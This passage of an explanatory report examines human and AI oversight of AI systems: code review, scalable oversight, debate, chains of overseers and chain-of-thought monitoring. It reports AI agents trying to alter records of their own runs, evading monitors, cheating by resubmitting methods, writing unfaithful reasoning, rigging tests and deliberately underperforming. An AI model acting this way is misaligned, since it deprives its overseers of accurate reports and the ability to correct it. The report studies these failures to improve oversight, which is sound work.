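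Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may have caught little, or the AI reviewers may have made up for its loss. The measures may also be too coarse, since He and colleagues point out that they miss undiscovered defects, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers also learn how a program works by reading other people's changes, so a company whose staff read less of its code may not find out how few of them understand it until there is a crisis.

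One company that pushed AI hard is not typical, and wider surveys show less uniform results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the pull request's author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. This gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account for much of it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time.

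In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in their dataset from the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) seems to contradict this, finding that the median project reviews almost every change, whoever wrote it. Both results can be true if a minority of projects produce a great deal of unreviewed agent code. Among the projects that do skip reviews, developers left 69% of agent-written tests unreviewed but only 25% of agent-written bug fixes. They seem to focus on the changes they consider riskier, which is sensible, but 25% is still well above the unreviewed rate for code that people wrote.

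### The fly that stood in for the group

Reviewers who do look closely can still miss a mistake if they look only at the result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. (Passi is also one of Mitchell's co-authors, so the two works are not independent.) Passi and Singh divide oversight into auditing after the work, monitoring during it, and steering, which means setting instructions and limits beforehand.

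In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The scientists found the mistake when they went through the agent's steps, and the lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a false result that looked equally sound.

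Auditing of this kind takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking how they reached their answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

A well-chosen signal can make monitoring much easier. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's legs were on the ground and when they were in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. He could check this at a glance, but only because he knew how flies walk. The plot also couldn't reveal every error. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one, and if an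 agent confuses the two, the curves still look right even though every label is attached to the wrong frame.

The team had to decide how much to tell the agent. It did slightly worse with a short prompt, which left it to work out the method itself, than with a long one that included intermediate steps and helper functions. But the long prompt cost more to run and required the scientists to do much of the thinking in advance, and detailed instructions prevent only the mistakes that whoever wrote them has foreseen.

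These cases show how competent people miss errors, but not how often. The scientists' job was to look for faults in agents, and few users have time to spend an afternoon checking a single average.

### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task get less practice at it, people who only watch lose track of what is happening, and people who approve request after request stop thinking about them. Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains its models on them, tired overseers will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and later models will produce more of them.

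The slogan combines fatigue, which comes from overseeing and may pass with rest, and loss of skill, which comes from no longer doing the work and would affect even people who delegate a task and never check it. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session in Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue. The evidence on skill is suggestive at best. The training loop is a plausible mechanism, but Mitchell and colleagues do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. The decline in review at He's company is a separate matter, because those reviewers had twice as much to read and may have been as capable as ever.

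People may adapt to overseeing agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two cases differ, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user has to authorise a step in a plan that is already under way. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence that people do adapt, but a study that tracked the same people's ability to catch errors over several years would provide much stronger evidence.

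### What might help

Asking people for fewer but more important decisions is the remedy with the most encouraging evidence. An organisation can let an agent do harmless things freely, have software check whatever needs no judgement, and present related actions to a person as one batch. The rate at which people reject plans suggests that they do engage with decisions of this size. But plans leave things out. Ana would have approved a plan to "move all addresses to the new database", because the agent found the 300 addresses that didn't fit only halfway through. The deletion would still have to be caught when the agent attempted it, and if a classifier did that, Ana would depend on its error rate.

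Deliberate friction makes people think before they approve. An interface can ask the overseer for her own view first, or ask what evidence would change her mind. Mitchell and colleagues cite research supporting such designs but admit that users may dislike them. The Stanford researchers found that friction in conversations with Claude was often productive because it led people to clarify what they wanted, though nobody had designed that friction as a safeguard. If an agent runs 300 commands and each requires a minute's thought, Ana spends five hours on a job she delegated to save time. Friction therefore has to be rare, and somebody has to decide in advance which actions require it.

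Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks address fatigue, and the decline during Anthropic's sessions is a reason to keep sessions short. But rest alone would achieve little, because testers who had seen only a few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands.

To counter loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues and the World Economic Forum piece both recommend regular practice without the AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. This fits Bainbridge's diagnosis better than any interface change. It is also expensive, because the organisation pays people to do work that a machine does faster, and neither text reports a trial of how much practice an overseer needs to stay competent.

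Any organisation could test whether these remedies work by planting an error for its own overseers to catch, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors should lead to a break, a rotation or retraining, but warn that records of missed errors could also be used for workplace surveillance. They would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The company that He and colleagues studied had a target for merged pull requests per engineer, so an engineer who spent an afternoon carefully reading a colleague's code did worse on that measure than one who approved it without comment and went back to producing more.

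## Can people judge work they could not do themselves?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment could probably have recognised most of the dangerous commands they approved if they had read them closely. But close reading is not enough when an AI system produces work that its overseer could not have produced. People still judge such work every day. Someone who can't cook can tell when soup is too salty, and a patient who knows nothing about surgery can tell whether his knee bends again. How well people can judge an AI's work in this way depends on how much easier the work is to check than to produce.

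### When checking is easier

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but checking that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes one multiplication. The person checking doesn't need to know how anyone found the two numbers or trust the person who supplied them.

Suppose an agent reports that a program has no security holes. One hole would disprove the report, but a reviewer who finds none can't be sure the report is right, because she may have missed one. More generally, a reviewer can reject work because of one flaw but must rule out every serious flaw to accept it. Checking is also hard when the results take decades to appear, as with a pension reform, or when people disagree about what a good result would be. And someone who checks only the answer can pass a bad method, as with the agent that used one fruit fly to represent the whole group.

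The evidence that comes with a piece of work can therefore matter more than the difference in ability between its author and its checker.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians can get unusually good evidence that a proof is correct. An author who uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics, writes a theorem and every step of its proof as code. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, a reader can rely on the theorem without following the proof, and without being nearly as good a mathematician as its author. The reader still has to check that the theorem's statement and definitions mean what she thinks they mean.

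On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

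OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one, and that the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts with detecting the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

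Somebody has to read those proofs, and even specialists find this difficult. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague could not tell whether the result was correct, and he found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

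AI-written proofs can also go wrong in places reviewers don't expect. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University is on the team behind First Proof, which tests AI systems on research-level problems. He says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the answers were hard to check, and that some contained mistakes nobody who understood the words would make. A reviewer who has learned where human authors tend to make mistakes may therefore look in the wrong places.

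Even when a computer has checked a proof in Lean, the written version that people read may not match it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a written paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of an estimate in Lemma 8.6, where OpenAI's paper claims more than the Lean code proves. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper can't be sure that its argument works.

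According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Almost two months later, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument.

A developer can decide how much of this burden falls on its readers. For ten earlier results, OpenAI's staff helped to formalise the proofs in Lean, and the company took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks that in October, too, it should have started with the verified manuscripts. For a claimed result on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, OpenAI has instead withheld a 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced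 that it is correct before releasing it, and until then other people cannot check it themselves.

### Research that no program can check

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional computing credit, and web access. The human authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

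The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, and had presented negative results as real findings on too little evidence. No automatic test would have caught this, because the code ran and the papers contained results. To catch it, the reviewers had to know what evidence would settle the question.

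They knew because they had spent months on the same question. The experiment is good evidence that experts can recognise research worse than their own, but it doesn't show whether they would recognise better research or find a subtle mistake in it. Reviewers this well prepared are also rare. Kirgis and colleagues recall that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

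Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, though repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

### Methods for weaker overseers

Scalable oversight is the collective name for methods that let weaker overseers, often helped by AI, supervise more capable systems. The simplest is to give the overseer an AI assistant. Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model, and did better than the model alone or people alone. (As the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found, people and AI together more often do worse than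 the better of the two.)

In another method, one AI model does the work and a second model, or another copy of the first, writes a critique pointing to each apparent flaw. The overseer then only has to judge whether each one is real, rather than search the whole work. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

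Kirgis and colleagues' experiment provides a more recent example. They told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A person who read the reviews could have stopped either project much earlier, without knowing the field as well as the authors did. But an overseer cannot learn from critiques about flaws that the critic misses. A critic that is a copy of the author may well miss the same mistakes the author did.

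Debate is meant to deal with this by giving the critic a reason to look hard for errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question before a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. Suppose they disagree about a proof with 200 steps. One debater says it is correct, and the other says step 143 fails. The first must then defend step 143, perhaps by splitting it into five smaller steps, and the second must say which of the five is wrong. Eventually they disagree about something so small that the judge can check it herself. She never reads the other 199 steps, which is justified only if the second debater, trained to win, would have attacked any weaker step.

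Using debate to help people judge such work depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, and researchers have tested this approach with human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges who heard two human debaters were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for those who heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar task in 2024, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

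In both experiments, the debaters' advantage over the judge was that they had read the story, which they could quote. An expert who reasons better than the judge can't share that advantage by quoting a text. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges, debate beat direct answering on tasks where only the debaters had the text, but gave mixed results where the judge lacked skill rather than information. People overseeing highly capable AI will often lack skill too.

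Weak-to-strong training aims to get good behaviour from a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. Suppose a weak model labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 80% of the time. A strong model trained on these labels could learn to copy the mistakes, but it already knows a lot about how people praise and complain, so it may work out what the labels are meant to capture and become more accurate than the weak model. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). With an additional training technique, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

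The hope is that people could train systems more capable than themselves in the same way, which is more plausible when their errors are scattered than when they are systematic. If the teacher always labels sarcasm as praise, the student may learn to do the same. A model trained on human judgements could similarly learn what people tend to approve, including their predictable mistakes. The researchers could measure the student's accuracy because they had the right answers, which people overseeing a system more capable than themselves would not have.

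### Chains of overseers

An overseer who is too weak to supervise a system directly could supervise one that is only slightly more capable than she is, then use it to supervise the next, more capable one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described a related scheme in 2018. In their scheme, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer them, and a new model learns from the combined answers and helps with harder questions.

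Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, calculate when such a chain should work. They treat oversight as a game and rate the players as in chess, with one rating for skill at overseeing (E_G) and another for skill at getting past the overseer (E_H). The overseer's chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, the overseer has a 50% chance of success. An overseer who is 400 points behind succeeds about 9% of the time, and one who is 400 points ahead succeeds about 91% of the time. These ratings are for one particular game. Each AI system also has a general rating, for which Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. In their model, skill at a game stays flat while a system is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once more ability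 no longer helps. The slope of the line is the number of points of skill at the game gained for each point of general ability.

Suppose the slope is 1 for both sides and a target system is 400 points ahead of a trusted overseer in general ability (the general gap). Suppose also that the target is exactly as good at getting past the overseer as the overseer is at catching it, so the domain gap is 0. The task must then favour overseers, because this overseer would have a 400-point advantage against a system of its own general ability.

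If the overseer checks the target directly, it has a 50% chance of success. If it instead checks an intermediate system that is only 200 points ahead of it in general ability, it keeps an advantage of 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time. The intermediate system, now trusted, then checks the target with the same advantage and the same chance of success. Both checks must succeed, so the chain works in 0.76 × 0.76, or about 57.7%, of cases. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

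| Steps | Overseer's advantage at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 320 points | 86.3% | 47.9% |
| 10 | 360 points | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Adding steps helps at first because each overseer faces a system closer to its own level. But an overseer's advantage can never exceed the 400 points that the task provides, so each step has at most about a 91% chance of succeeding, and every extra step is another chance to fail. Adding a second step raises each step's chance of success by 26 percentage points, which outweighs the risk of relying on two steps. Adding a third raises it by only six more, which is too little to make up for the added risk.

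Chains of checks don't help if the task doesn't favour the overseer. With a domain gap of 400 points instead of 0, a single check succeeds about 9% of the time and a chain of two about 6%.

Engels and colleagues measured how performance changes with general ability in four games between language models. In their main debate test, judges improved with general ability, while debaters did not get better at misleading them. In a game where one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects it, general ability helped the model hiding the fault more than the inspector. The other two games were Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer among them, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company. When the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability and the number of oversight steps is optimal, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in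 debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who picks at random between two answers is right half the time.

These percentages are rough guides to four games, not forecasts. AI models played every role, so the games include no tired or biased human overseers, and the systems misbehaved because the researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains from them, assuming that one step's failure does not make the next more likely. If all the systems in a chain share a blind spot from similar training, the true chance could be quite different. Their debates also assume that the two debaters oppose each other. The hidden faults in the code game were often obvious to people. A real overseer may also have help that the games leave out, such as more time,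 several independent checks or the option of rejecting a system they can't assess.

The model is more useful as a guide to which tasks an overseer should prefer, namely those in which a more capable system gains little ability to mislead its checker. A Lean proof is close to the ideal, since a brilliant author is no more likely than a mediocre one to get an invalid step past the program that checks it. The paper also considers what happens when people repeat a check many times and a single failure is permanent. With one check a month and a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of having avoided failure falls to one half after 69 months, a little under six years.

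### When the debaters are more persuasive than people

Human judges in a debate would have to listen to systems that argue better than people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions on British policy questions by an average of 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more.

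The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of text it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, debaters who had practised against it did just as well. Persuasiveness rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. People could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought they had been lied to.

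This is a problem for an overseer who hears only one side, such as an agent's explanation of why its own work is sound. Most of the effect had gone when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that won't help her much, because she may have to approve the work right away.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against debate, because nobody argued back in their conversations and the questions were about policy, where people can reasonably disagree. In a debate, an equally fluent opponent has a reason to expose false claims. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But debate still requires the judge to recognise a good rebuttal, and Hackenburg and colleagues' listeners were poor at a closely related task. If one debater makes 37 claims and the other answers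 each of them, a judge who can't verify any may side with whoever sounds better informed. The results suggest strictly limiting the length of arguments and the number of claims, or requiring debaters to point to evidence the judge can check. It is still unclear whether such limits would be enough for questions beyond the judge's own ability.

### Using AI to do the safety research

Developers also hope that AI will work out how to make other AI systems safe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this on ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an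 hour, received a score from a separate evaluation program, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was partly luck.

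The agents produced far more methods than people could check by running them again. So each agent had to write a short paper on its method before it saw any results. The researchers then froze the paper so that the agent could not change its reasons afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared it with the paper. After the runs, the researchers' monitoring confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, most often an agent resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. None of the 39 became a reported method. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the final review of suspected cases, so it was judging copies of itself, and nobody knows how much cheating the monitoring missed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

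In one experiment, which resembled a single link in a chain of overseers, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. However, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 differed very little in ability, and Sonnet 5 had been using the same kind of audit to improve its data.

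In all of this, people defined success in advance by choosing the faults and the tests, and the agents then searched for methods that scored well. This saved human effort, since nobody had to judge 1,601 proposals one at a time. But it doesn't show how AI would do on safety research problems that have no such test, which Chen and colleagues say include scalable oversight itself.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about that kind of research. They argue that it could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that both people and AI miss, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. The developer would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. With a score on a deception test, as with the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, somebody still has to judge whether what the computer checked is what people care about. When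 a more capable model fails in a new way, the agents have no score to improve until somebody notices the failure and builds a test for it.

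## Can people see what an AI system is doing and why?

To notice a new kind of failure, people need evidence of what a system is doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. That evidence comes mainly from records of actions, the chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem), measurements inside the model, and tests before release.

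### Records of actions

The program that runs an agent's commands can log them. If Ana's agent deletes 300 addresses, the log records the command, the time and the table. This is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the agent's own account, provided the agent can't edit the log. An agent might plausibly try to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried to alter records of their own runs.

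A log doesn't show why an agent did something. Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which an agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. The log contains only the actions, so whoever reads it has to guess the plan. Ana's log would show the same command whether her agent deleted the 300 addresses because it took them for duplicates or to get rid of an error message.

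Often there is no single complete log. Ana's agent may run on one company's model, inside another company's app, and use the shop's own database. A March 2026 report by NIST, the American standards agency, names fragmented logging as an obstacle to monitoring, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, cites the same report as finding that model providers, deploying organisations and app developers each have different information, and that there are no validated methods for monitoring AI systems in use.

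AI agents produce more logs than people can read, so developers typically have another AI model read them. 凤凰网 reports on an AISI simulation in which such a monitor saw only the models' actions, and recent models evaded it more often than earlier ones did. The researchers had asked the models to try to evade the monitor and had switched off their safeguards, though the newest named model refused in most runs. The monitor still caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions.

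### The chain of thought as a window

Models that reason before they act write down some information that a log omits. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued for monitoring this reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. When a model exploits a flaw in a test or obeys instructions hidden in a website, its reasoning often reveals this, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". An automated monitor that reads the reasoning can block the action or alert a person.

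A model may write down its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and that tendency could fade. But on hard problems it may need to. Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the Transformer, in which information passes through a fixed stack of layers to produce each word or piece of a word. A result from a high layer can't return to a lower one unless the model writes something down and reads it again. Suppose a problem takes 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and one pass through the layers has room for 20. The model then has to write down intermediate results at least nine times.

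If the worst harms require long planning, the plan should leave traces in the text. Korbak and colleagues caution that a model could use words in a private sense that people can't decode, or write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. Some dangerous actions, such as deleting 300 addresses, need hardly any reasoning.

### Do models write down what influenced them?

In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions with hints about the answer, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint in cases where it had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for them. Both models are now old, but these are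 still the best-known figures on the question.

The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for contradictions. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, each time with a plausible argument. The model has probably fitted at least one of those arguments to an answer it was already going to give. Reasoning models did better than others in this study, but not perfectly.

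These experiments may make a model's written steps look less informative than they are. In work described by Exame, Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape those steps without the model mentioning it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

An overseer needs only enough of an account of the model's reasoning to notice trouble. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research in which models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes scoring the text on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Both measures are useful, but a text could score well on them and still leave out a motive.

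Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In a simulated security task, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review records in which the older GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, Exame reports.

Nobody has explained the drop, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, but that alone wouldn't explain the drop, because the same two models did better when the monitor saw less. Perhaps the reasoning contained a plausible excuse for each violation. Without the rate of false alarms, we can't tell whether the monitor became worse at recognising violations or only more lenient. Other experiments, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, found cases in which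 the chain of thought exposed problems that the actions alone did not. A monitor could sensibly judge the actions first and then read the reasoning, using it to add alarms but not to cancel any. This would cost more and raise more false alarms.

### Why grading the reasoning spoils it

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and a grader rewards good results. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug. It writes in its chain of thought that it will change the test so that it always passes, and then does so. The grader rewards the agent because the test passes. Anyone who reads the chain of thought can see what happened and repair the grader.

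Suppose the developer also lets the grader read the chain of thought and penalize any mention of cheating. The agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If the grader still misses some of the cheating in the code, cheating without mentioning it gets more reward, so training reinforces it. The developer would see the mentions of cheating disappear and might conclude that the cheating had stopped.

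For this reason OpenAI does not train against the chain of thought, which means that graders should not reward or punish what a model writes there. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it counted this among the company's good practices because it reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

Even so, some pressure on the reasoning remains. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model may write both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also change how the reasoning looks. Over many rounds of training, a developer who uses the chain of thought to find and fix exploitable tests also favours exploits that the text did not reveal. Even a reward for brevity might lead a model to skip steps that an overseer needs. Korbak and colleagues still don't want an absolute rule against grading the reasoning, because teaching a model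 to reason more safely could be worth some loss of visibility.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* suggests that in March 2026 the company still considered its models' poor control over their written reasoning good news. A model that can't control what it writes while reasoning will have trouble hiding anything there.

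Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, including while deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The system card, a technical document that accompanies the model, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

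The same overview describes Astra as better behaved. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaves less, or that it misbehaves as often and leaves fewer clues. Other OpenAI tests support the conclusion that it misbehaves less, but a count of flags is weaker evidence when the model has also become harder to monitor.

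AISI's measurements support this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In the most striking result, reported by 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra worked without any written steps and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. This undermines the argument that a model has to write down its reasoning, since it now has to do so only for harder problems. Recent models also got better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this unprompted.

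OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and colleagues find that better basic training and some architecture changes help models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia reports that in some trials, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

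How easy a model is to monitor depends partly on developers' choices. A fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but Inc. Russia notes that the longer text takes more computing and time. Developers also choose the architecture. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before it produces the next word, so it can take more steps between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and publish monitorability. OpenAI did publish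 the decline in monitorability, which an outsider could not have established alone, but it released the model anyway.

To base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on monitoring a model's chain of thought, a developer has to show that the monitor usually works. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says the developer must also show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. This gets harder to show with every improvement in models' ability to reason without writing it down.

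### Looking inside the model

While a model runs, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. One of the simpler tools is the probe, a small program trained on example activations to tell apart, say, honest and deceptive answers. Researchers can then run the probe on new activations, where it might detect a lie that the model's chain of thought doesn't reveal.

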